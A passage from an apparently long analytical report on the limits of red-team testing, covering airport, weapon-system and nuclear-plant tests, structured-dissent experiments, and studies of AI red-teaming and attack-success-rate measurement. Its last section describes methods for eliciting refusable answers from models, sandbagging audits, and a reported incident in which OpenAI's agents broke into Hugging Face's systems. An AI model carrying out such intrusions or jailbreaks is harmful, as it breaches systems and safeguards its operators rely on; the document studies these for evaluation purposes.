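The FAA required local testers to put simulated bombs in uncluttered bags, which probably helped airports pass. A passenger who saw only the local test results would have thought the checkpoints much safer than the red team found them to be.

### What a scope contains

Before a security test, the testers and the system's owner usually agree in writing on what the testers may do. Most of the limits have a good reason, but nearly every one prevents the testers from trying some kind of attack.

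| Element | Usual reason for the limit | Attacks it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | A live system may be too important to risk | Entry through a neighbouring system |
| Methods | Some attacks could injure people or destroy equipment | Sabotage, violence and blackmail |
| Hours and duration | Testers are expensive, and staff have other work | Attacks at night, or ones that take months |
| Tools | Secret tools lose their value once someone detects them | Attacks by a state with tools as good |
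| Knowledge given to testers | The owner wants to imitate an outsider | Attacks by an insider, or by someone who has studied the system for years |
| Stop conditions | A test must end before it causes an accident | The later stages of an attack |
| Legal authority | Breaking into a computer without its owner's permission is usually a crime | Entry through suppliers or employees' own devices |

Large organisations set some of the rules and scope for security testers centrally. *Pentagon Defines Scope, Authorities of Cyber Red Teams* (Edwards, 2024) reports on a policy that the Pentagon's chief information officer issued in May 2024.

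Knowledge differs from the other elements because an owner can give testers more of it than an attacker would have. A team with the design documents can examine much more in a week, so its failure to break in is stronger evidence that the system is secure. But if the team does break in, the owner can object that a real attacker would not have had the documents.

### Tests of American weapon systems

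GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) examined the Pentagon's cyber tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the weapons tested had faults that could stop a mission, and testers found them using mostly simple methods. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several looked up default passwords online.

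A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time needed to crack a password is a poor measure of security, because an enemy with months to spend does not care whether it takes hours or days. That objection is fair, but the easy successes also limited what the tests could find. Testers were short of time, so they looked for the quickest way in and did not try to identify every fault. They could therefore leave untested a harder route that an enemy might use.

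Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks. One team had only 41 hours because outside events cut its test short. The tests generally left out industrial control systems and devices with no Internet connection, and none of those GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. Security concerns kept one team from attacking through classified networks. Another team worked in a laboratory and had to simulate the weapon's outside communications. One test had to stop for safety reasons after the team scanned the system, a basic step that most attackers would take.

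Repairs were as slow as at the airports. One programme had corrected only 1 of 20 faults from an earlier assessment, and the next team used the same faults to take control. Officials said they had identified a solution and blamed a contractor's error for the failure to install it.

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure. Some, whose systems had never had a cyber test, pointed to a list of the security controls they had installed. Others dismissed their test results as unrealistic because the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the NSA replied that this help made up for limits on time and money that an enemy would not face. Extra information and access can reasonably make up for limited time, but not for excluded targets, because a detailed network diagram is of little use to a team that is not allowed to test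 the network.

### How an exclusion disappears

One of the weapon systems in the review ran partly on its contractor's corporate networks, which the test team could not attack. Test agency officials told GAO that they could not fully assess the system. The limit had practical reasons, since the contractor owned the networks and an attack might have disrupted its other work.

GAO does not say what the testers found, so the rest of this example is invented. Suppose the system has ten serious faults, four of them in the contractor's networks, which are excluded from the test. The testers find the other six, and engineers repair them. The full test report lists the exclusion among its limitations. The programme office's one-page summary says that testers found six serious faults and all six are repaired. An official deciding whether to buy the weapon reads the summary and concludes that its cyber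 faults are fixed. Both documents are accurate, but the weapon enters service with four serious faults.

A summary can mislead in the same way when a test finds nothing. In the earlier calculation, such a test left a 2% chance of a fault if everything was in scope and an 18% chance if only half the danger was. A reader who isn't told about the exclusions will assume the chance is 2%.

GAO's evidence for this process is indirect. GAO found that officials were overconfident, which would be expected if test summaries left out exclusions. But some of these officials' systems had never been tested, so their overconfidence must have had another cause.

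### What the Pentagon's test office reports

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) has warned about limited scope for years. According to Federal News Network, its fiscal year 2015 report partly blamed the military's cyber weaknesses on commanders' reluctance to include realistic cyber threats in training. DOT&E's fiscal year 2019 *Cyber Assessments* found a widening gap between the abilities of its red teams and those of hostile states. It warned that tests without a fully representative enemy might leave a "false sense of confidence". DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* counted 49 assessments in fiscal year 2022 but said that staff and resource shortages still limited how well red teams could portray a hostile state.

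DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes efforts to loosen two of the limits. The office wants to expand the range of attacks that red teams may carry out during exercises without putting real missions at undue risk. It has also been working with the owners of sensitive networks so that red teams get permission in time.

The main remedy for short tests is a long campaign. An earlier DOT&E report contrasted one- or two-week exercises with operations in which red teams stay on a network longer and can work more stealthily. The office ran six such campaigns in fiscal year 2025. Red teams used access to one command's networks to prepare attacks in other parts of the world, which a test confined to a single command would have ruled out. The office also sponsored nine missions in which teams tried to enter secure buildings. The teams found physical weaknesses that would let an intruder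 reach the networks inside, and a test limited to remote attacks would have missed them.

The same report says that Navy ships exposed to red-team attacks had begun to report more incidents. DOT&E credits a defence team that works with the ships and circulates planned responses before each assessment. The crews may have become better at spotting real attacks, or better prepared for the test days. Comparing the results with those from unannounced attacks would help to distinguish the two.

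### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the private guards at American nuclear plants with mock attacks. The mock attackers may not go beyond the "design basis threat", a largely secret description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. It specifies their number, weapons, explosives and tactics.

Some limit is unavoidable, because a company's guards cannot be expected to defeat an army. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes how the NRC set the limit after September 11. The NRC based the number of attackers partly on the size of known terrorist cells, assumed that several cells would not attack one plant together, and left out attacks from the air. A 1967 rule also excused plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". NRC officials said the rule was originally meant to cover an attack from Cuba.

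The choice of weapons was more controversial. The NRC's threat analysts dropped some weapons from their draft after the nuclear industry objected, partly because of cost. The five-member commission that heads the agency then removed two more that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use. NRC officials said the analysts had made their changes after studying the intelligence further, but GAO noted that the intelligence had not changed. Cost is a good reason not to require a plant to defend against a weapon, even one that terrorists could get. But someone reading the final list could not tell whether a weapon was left out because of cost or because terrorists could not get it.

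Plants received 8 to 12 weeks' notice of each drill's date, and the attackers usually struck soon after the agreed start time. Before one drill, an employee on a safety inspection made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would choose. Drills ended as soon as the guards stopped the attackers, so a plant with good outer defences might never have its inner ones tested.

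At one site, guards used the scope to plan their defence. In two of the three mock attacks, they left their outdoor posts once they had accounted for the maximum number of attackers in the design basis threat, even though those posts covered a gap the attackers had made in the perimeter. In a real attack, they could not have known whether more attackers were coming.

The NRC noticed this and other problems and concluded that it could not validate the site's defences in those two attacks. The operator told GAO that it had spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the site then passed a second inspection. The drills were good at exposing faults within their assumptions, but GAO concluded that a plant's ability to withstand a real attack depended on how closely the attack resembled the one in the rules.

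The public cannot make that comparison, because the NRC keeps the details of the threat and the drill results secret. This protects the plants, but it means an outsider can learn that plants "generally performed well" without learning how strong the attackers were.

### The company that supplied both sides

In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wrote to the NRC's chairman that the arrangement was "a blatant conflict of interest". The group had expected the NRC to set up its own team.

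The NRC (2004) replied that September and gave a fuller defence in its *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. The agency accepted that people might perceive a conflict of interest. It required Wackenhut to keep its attackers separate from its guards, and no attacker could take part in a drill at his own plant. The NRC designed and ran the drills and judged the results.

These rules deal fairly well with the risk that a guard would go easy on his colleagues. They do less about the company's interest in the outcome, since it could lose a contract if the attackers beat its guards. An inspector can check whether attackers followed the plan, but it is much harder to tell whether they tried as hard as they could. The Department of Energy had also proposed providing the attackers itself, and an inquiry into the arrangement looked at how NRC staff had handled that proposal.

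### Remedies and the evidence for them

The easiest remedy is to report exclusions next to the results. DOT&E has told the Air Force that its test plan for a new command-and-control system should include a detailed list of cyber test limitations and ways to reduce them. A list written before the test is harder to leave out afterwards, but officials may still not read it.

Testers can also simulate a step that the rules forbid. When nobody noticed an attack on a weapon system, the test team told the operators about it to see how they would respond. The Nuclear Energy Institute similarly suggested letting attackers in power plant tests continue through each layer of defence even after the guards would have stopped them. NRC officials thought this worth considering but had not worked out how to do it. Simulation again requires adjudication, because somebody has to decide that the forbidden step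 would have worked.

Financial regulators have combined several remedies in threat-led testing. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Specialists first study who might attack a particular bank and how. A red team then imitates those attackers on the bank's live systems for weeks or months, and only a small control group inside the bank knows about it. If the red team gets stuck, the control group can give it a "leg-up", such as a password, to let it test the later stages. Since January 2025, EU law has required such tests of selected financial institutions, normally at least every three years. The authorities must validate the scope of each test.

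Even these tests exclude methods that criminals use. TIBER-EU does not let testers bribe or threaten employees, or destroy equipment. Intelligence about known attackers is also a poor guide to new kinds of attack. The Bank of England publishes anonymized summaries of CBEST findings, which show that the tests uncover real weaknesses but not whether tested banks suffer fewer successful attacks than similar untested banks.

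It is harder to have someone independent set the scope. GAO recommended that the NRC keep its threat analysts away from the industry and have another office collect the industry's comments. GAO also recommended that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for deciding what private guards need not defend against. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed. It said that its analysts had gone back to finishing their proposals before consulting the industry, and that detailed criteria could restrict the commissioners too much.

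The best evidence for any of these remedies is that wider or more realistic tests find more faults. DOT&E has observed that longer cyber tests generally reveal more weaknesses than shorter ones. GAO recommended in 2003 that nuclear drills use laser equipment to simulate gunfire, and the NRC adopted it the following year. In one later drill, the lasers showed that several guards were firing at attackers who were out of range. The older method relied on participants' judgment and could easily have missed this.

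The NRC also approved an option that could show how much a plant's security depends on the assumed threat. A plant that clearly defeated the first two mock attacks could volunteer to face attackers stronger than the rules required. The results would show how much margin the best plants had but provide little information about the weaker ones, which would not qualify.

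## Experiments on assigned dissent and structured analysis

Organisations have tried to improve how people think before any test begins by appointing a devil's advocate, asking planners to imagine that their plan has failed, or giving analysts a fixed procedure for comparing explanations. Since the reforms that followed the Iraq estimate, the law has required American intelligence agencies to use such methods where appropriate. Psychologists have tested several of these methods in controlled experiments, which have the comparison groups that the case histories lack.

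A technique may give people more ideas, make their judgments more accurate or change their decisions, and it can do one of these without doing the others. For example, a group might list twenty more ways for a plan to fail and still be no better at estimating whether the plan will fail.

### Structured conflict in strategy cases

Many of the early experiments compared three ways of running a meeting. In devil's advocacy, half the group proposes a plan and the other half criticises it. In dialectical inquiry, the second half proposes a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and the two halves debate. In the consensus method, everyone discusses the problem freely and looks for an answer they can all accept.

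Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students analyse a written case about company strategy using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. Raters judged the groups' recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both beat consensus on both measures, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more eager to keep working together and more willing to accept their group's decision. In a real organisation, that could matter as much as the quality of the plan, because people who dislike a decision may carry it out badly.

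Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, offer an explanation for the better plans. Unlike the consensus groups, the conflict groups produced recommendations and assumptions of significantly higher quality than the average of their own members working alone. This suggests that free discussion failed to use some of what the members knew. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-advancing middle managers, who resemble the intended users of these methods more than students do. Structured conflict again outperformed consensus.

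Other experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, though the groups using it took longer. An experiment that replaced the written case with a computerised business game also got different results from the original. Some structured criticism seems better than none on this kind of task, but it is unclear which kind is best.

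According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the available experiments found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. De Dreu and Weingart's own meta-analysis covered ordinary disagreement in teams, where more conflict about the task went with worse performance on average. Both findings can be true because a devil's advocate argues for a limited time under agreed rules, whereas a team that argues constantly may be doing so because its work is going badly.

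In the strategy cases, "better" meant that raters thought more highly of a plan. The company was imaginary, so nobody tested whether the plan would have worked.

### Sincere dissenters and assigned ones

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that an assigned critic can replace a real one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) reprints her description of an experiment about how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant read preprogrammed arguments that seemed to come from other people. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two others also favored low compensation. A third person, B, either agreed with them or argued for high compensation. When B disagreed, some participants believed this was B's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments in both cases.

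Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for the view they already held, while those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides more evenly. An assigned critic may therefore leave people more comfortable with their first opinion, because they have heard the objections and answered them.

In a second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, 2001) compared a sincere minority with three versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere minority led to more and better solutions than any of the three. This is evidence about generating ideas, and it does not show that the groups judged more accurately or reached different decisions.

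Listeners have a good reason to give sincere dissent more weight than assigned dissent. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that a plan is bad, and a colleague objects to half of bad plans and a tenth of good ones. If she objects, the chance that the plan is bad rises to 68%, even before the manager hears her reasons. If he has assigned her to object, she will do so whatever she thinks, so he learns nothing from the objection itself. But this can't fully explain why sincere dissent has more effect, because one version of Nemeth's devil's advocate was known to believe the position he had been told to argue, and he still had less effect than an unassigned dissenter.

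An experiment with 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations found a similar difference between real and assigned dissent among experienced people. Participants worked in groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or disagreed from the start, and some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

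An organisation whose members all agree cannot order one of them to disagree sincerely. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth recommends the practice of an investment firm where, after a stock has been chosen, somebody spends several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and then defends it under questioning. She calls this "a clone of authentic dissent". It takes more work than a brief role-play, but one firm's experience is not enough to tell whether it improves the investments.

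### Premortems

In a premortem, planners imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. This makes criticism part of everyone's task, so nobody has to appear disloyal. Supporters often cite a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. Collins, in *The premortem*, quotes the popular version of its finding, that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

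Participants in the experiment explained imagined events, and the researchers counted and classified their reasons. The researchers did not measure whether the reasons were correct, because an imagined event has no true cause to compare them with. They also found that certainty mattered more than looking back from the future. Participants gave more reasons when they took the event as definite, whether they placed it in the past or the future.

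Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons, did. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Suppose planners give a plan an 80% chance of success, then lower this to 60% after a premortem. If plans of that kind succeed half the time, the planners' error has fallen from 30 points to 10. If such plans succeed 85% of the time, the error has grown from 5 points to 25. Planners are often overconfident, so the first case is probably more common, but the experiment could not show which case applied because nobody knew whether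 the lockdown plan would work.

EFCOG, an association of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems done on real projects over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. It concluded that the method was far better at bringing out risks. However, the reviewers were practitioners judging their own method, and listing more risks does not show that fewer projects went wrong.

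There is even less evidence from government, partly because some premortems there were deliberately left unrecorded. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems in government, warn that a leak to the press or Congress could undermine support for a strategy, and that participants might use the exercise to water the strategy down. They therefore worked "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record". That probably helped people speak freely, but it also prevents anyone from later comparing their fears with what happened.

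### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from favouring evidence that fits what they already believe. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. In each cell she rates how consistent the evidence is with the hypothesis, usually from −2 to +2. She removes evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well. She adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

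The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes shows the appeal of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which sets aside evidence that fits every hypothesis. The alloy suited both rockets and centrifuges, so an analyst using ACH would have set it aside. The wall thickness matched Iraq's rockets exactly and counted against centrifuges, so the analyst would have kept it. But a CIA analyst who believed that Iraq would build whatever it could might have marked the thick walls as neutral, and the ACH table would then have supported his view that the tubes were for centrifuges.

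Ignoring the positive marks can also give strange results. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it, so A scores −2. Hypothesis B has almost no support, but only one piece of evidence mildly contradicts it, so it scores −1 and ACH ranks it first.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran a randomised trial with 50 working analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half were trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and used it, and the other half worked as they liked. All of them had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, knowing each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve traits were in each tribe. The researchers used Bayes' rule, treating the traits as independent,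 to calculate that the man had a 46% chance of belonging to the Conda tribe, the highest of the four.

| What the analysts did | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how well the evidence separated the hypotheses | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
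| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% of the 16 who could be checked |
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |

ACH made the analysts more thorough but hardly changed how often they were right, probably partly because its steps don't include considering base rates. Here the base rates were the tribes' shares of the population, 30% for the Conda and 5% for the Acanda. The researchers' probabilities imply that the twelve traits alone favoured these two tribes about equally, so an analyst who ignored population had little reason to prefer the Conda, the correct answer.

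The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Nine of 25 analysts in the ACH group and eight of 24 in the other group chose correctly. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 24 percentage points worse with ACH to 29 points better. Still, the result gives little support to a method that agencies teach widely.

The analysts also estimated the probability of each tribe. These estimates should add up to 100%, but they averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. The average error was 26 points with ACH and 21 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ACH users were much better at rating how useful each piece of evidence was, but those who rated it best did not give noticeably more accurate probabilities.

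A simple correction helped far more than the training. If an analyst's four estimates were 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the researchers took five points off each so that they added up to 100%. Corrections of this kind cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15.

Critics can object that intelligence seldom comes with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence, such as a "likely" background check and informants of differing reliability. They asked the graduates whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The question had no correct answer, so they tested whether each person's judgments were consistent. The ACH group did no better than the control group on any of the tests.

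Earlier trials are also discouraging. A 2008 experiment by Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced bias in people without analytic experience but not in those with it, although only 24 people took part. Karvetski and Mandel also cite a 2019 experiment by Whitesmith, in which ACH did not reduce the bias it was designed to counter, and another experiment in which people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent. Pointing out the overlap made the error worse. A red team reviewing the Iraq estimate would have needed to spot the same problem, since several groups of experts had relied on the same mistakes when they judged the tubes unsuitable for rockets.

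Analysts may need less protection from confirmation bias than Heuer supposed. In a more recent study of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, about two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides, and 19% relied only on evidence that supported a hypothesis.

### Comparison with the case histories

The Iraq estimate provides the strongest objection to dismissing ACH on the basis of these trials. In the tribe experiment, the researchers supplied all four hypotheses and all the untrained analysts identified them, so ACH could not have improved on that. In 2002 the agencies had never seriously examined the hypothesis that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. A procedure that made someone write that hypothesis down might have been valuable even if it did not improve the calculations that followed. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are murkier than their task,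 so a method that does not help on an easy problem is unlikely to help on a hard one. That is a good argument about weighing evidence, but it doesn't settle whether ACH helps people think of a missing explanation.

Evidence from both the laboratory and the field shows that people often adopt a technique without following it. Only five of the 25 ACH analysts ranked the hypotheses by contrary evidence alone, as their training required. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which was probably better than the official method. Dhami and colleagues also found that the scoring rule in the British defence ministry's manual differs from Heuer's. An agency that records how many of its papers used ACH may therefore not know how its analysts weighed the evidence.

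Experiments and case histories conflict most over sincere dissent. In Nemeth's experiments it worked better than role-play, but the Energy Department's experts sincerely rejected the centrifuge theory for more than a year without changing the CIA's position. A colonel also dismissed the Israeli analyst's sincere warning about Hamas in July 2023. Nemeth measured thoughts and solutions, whereas the experts and the analyst needed someone with authority to change a decision. Nemeth's participants also had no plan to defend and no superior to contradict.

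A student group that criticises its own proposal can rewrite it straight away, but the officials who played the SIGMA games, or the staff who inherited Desert Crossing, would have had to persuade others to give up a policy. None of these experiments put a group in that position, so they do not show whether a devil's advocate or a premortem would have helped.

Agencies could test the effect on accuracy by assigning a technique at random to half of a large set of routine forecasts and later scoring all of them against events. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 350 forecasts in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. To study the effect on decisions as well, agencies would have to record policymakers' intentions before they read each forecast and their actions afterwards.

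## Studies of how AI red-teaming is done

Researchers who study AI red-teaming can attack one system thousands of times, then change a single condition and attack it again. They can also deliberately train a fault into a model and see whether testers find it. Neither is possible with a war game or an intelligence estimate. However, most AI red-teaming happens inside companies, which publish only part of what they do.

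### How an exercise runs today

Microsoft's AI red team dates from 2018, and by October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The team starts by asking what a system can do and where people will use it, chooses the harms that matter most, and works backwards to how a criminal, or an ordinary user by accident, could cause them. Operators write some attacks by hand and use software to generate variations and score the responses. They bring in specialists to judge answers about subjects such as medicine or weapons. The red team identifies risks, and the teams that build the products are responsible for fixing them.

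Other exercises differ widely in length and access. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. Testers had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Human testers typically used a chat window, while automated ones connected through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

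Outside testers usually see less of a system than its developer does. According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), external auditors generally have only black-box access to a model before release, so they can send it inputs and read its outputs but cannot examine its internals. The developer also normally decides how to respond to the results. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, note that tests of dangerous capabilities are widely used to trigger safety plans, citing plans from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

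Outsiders can get more access after an accident, but still on restricted terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators were limited to seven questions agreed with OpenAI in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, which served its legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets but gave it a say in what was published.

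### Missing structure in the exercises of 2022 and 2023

Many criticisms of AI red-teaming go back to the first large exercises. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six of them in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. Five tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the sixth was the public event at DEF CON in 2023. Some organisers looked for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, but more asked testers to find "harmful" behaviour in general.

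Organisers hoped that a broad request would produce varied attacks, but some testers with limited time kept attacking in the same area, where harmful answers were easy to get. More difficult areas may have gone untested. The Pentagon's weapon testers had also looked for the quickest way in when they were short of time. Invited experts explored different risks in more detail. They had fewer limits on their time and sometimes received a version of the model without its safety guardrails.

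Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. One released its full set of 38,961 attacks, while another withheld its findings because they concerned national security. That secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how thorough the search was.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater". They proposed questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as which version of the model is under test, what level of risk is acceptable, and who must make the repairs. Besides the six cases, they drew on a broad survey of research papers and on public comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. All of this material was public, so it could not show everything companies were doing privately.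 The 2026 review suggests that disclosure is still a problem, since some recent publications mention red-teaming without describing what the testers were told to do.

### Testing models and testing whole systems

Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teams concentrate on faults in models and neglect the products, people and organisations around them. They want red-teaming at two levels, the model and the whole system, with the second covering seven stages from inception to retirement. At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During design, it would ask how users might come to rely too much on the system and whether anyone could monitor it properly.

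Microsoft's experience supports testing whole systems rather than AI models alone. In one operation, testers found that a video-processing service used an outdated component, which could have let an attacker reach internal resources through a specially made file. A test of the model alone would have missed this, because the fault was in ordinary software. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and that the most effective attacks combined several weaknesses in a system.

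Microsoft's red team was testing whole systems by 2024, so the narrowing is not universal. But the team mostly tests products and models that already exist, so its work does not replace the early questioning that Majumdar and colleagues want. Their proposal draws on experience in cybersecurity and on systems theory. Finding out whether early questioning prevents faults would require comparing products reviewed from the start with similar products tested only at the end.

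Microsoft has begun to examine the gap in testing across languages. It gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, then tested them in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. But all four languages have plenty of training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say it remains unclear how well refusals would carry over to languages with less.

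They also warn that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, and reasonably recommend repeated rounds of testing and repair to make attacks more expensive. They do not report how many of the faults their team found were later repaired, so their paper cannot show whether Microsoft avoids the backlogs that auditors found in airport security.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

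Developers often summarise red-teaming results with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates are meaningless because the rates measure different things.

One published study compared two methods of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, and reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for the older one. But the new method collected 392 responses to each request and used the most promising one, while the older method collected one. If a request produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The new method could therefore have scored far higher without being any better on a single try.

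Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition alone works. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and put them to an older model, Llama 2, without any special method. The earlier study had reported a 31% success rate from asking this model once. When Chouldechova and colleagues made each request 50 times, with the model's randomness set high, at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best special method in the earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but most of that method's apparent advantage over a plain request may have come from the number of tries.

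Both ways of counting are valid, but the chance of at least one success in many tries should not be compared with a rate based on single tries. The first may be more useful to someone defending a public chatbot, because a real attacker can usually try again.

The choice of requests can also distort the result. The same set of 160 included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly any company would forbid its model to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that a helpful answer would clearly break the policy in only one case, be borderline in seven, and be clearly allowed in two. A model that answered all ten would look very unsafe on this measure even though its developer prohibited few of those answers.

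Somebody also has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and with thousands of responses the judge is usually another AI model. Suppose the true success rate is *α*. The judge recognises a share *t* of real successes and mistakenly counts a share *f* of failures as successes. On average, the measured rate will be

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

In an example from the paper, attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If the judge has *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 on the first system but *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the second, the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. A buyer would conclude that the second system was safer, although only the judge's mistakes differed. As with the umpires in a war game, one has to know which side a judge's mistakes favour as well as how often it is right.

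Red-teaming is still a valid way to find faults, because one confirmed example proves that a fault exists, however the testers found it. The criticism applies when a company uses a success rate to claim that its new model is safer than its old one or a competitor's. The TSA eventually set up separate tests to measure performance at airports for much the same reason.

### An experiment on the wording of instructions

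Feffer and colleagues identified thirteen ways in which testers' instructions on what to look for, and the settings of those instructions, differed across the 228 exercises and methods they reviewed. The instructions differed in how narrowly they named the risk, how long they were, whether they gave examples and whether they defined harm. The other nine differences were in the testers' expertise, the target and how testers reached it, the guidelines on what they could do, their role, the evaluation method, the reporting format, limits on time and other resources, whether people worked at the same time, and incentives.

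The researchers then tested the effect of the four text features. They started with real instructions from five exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest covered instructions for making a particular poison.

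One AI model, GLM-4.7-Flash, carried out all the attacks. It wrote 100 from each set and refined them by a fixed procedure against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 remained after the researchers discarded failed responses. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response out of ten, and six or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
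|---|---|
| Risk named broadly | 18.3% |
| Risk named at the middle level | 16.1% |
| Risk named as one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short text | 18.0% |
| Medium text | 14.9% |
| Long text | 19.2% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Examples | 21.7% |
| No definition of harm | 18.7% |
| Definition of harm | 15.1% |

Examples made the largest difference, raising the success rate by about half. Long texts did better than short ones before the researchers adjusted for other differences, but worse afterward. Medium-length texts did worst in both cases. The researchers suggest that a short text leaves the attacker free to use what it already knows and a long one gives it plenty of material, while a medium one restricts it without helping much. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

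Naming a risk more precisely changed the success rate differently for each type of harm. For harm to autonomy, the rate fell from 19.2% with the broadest instructions to 15.3% with the narrowest, and for physical harm it fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% with the broadest instructions to 16.0% at the middle level, then rose to 22.7% with the narrowest.

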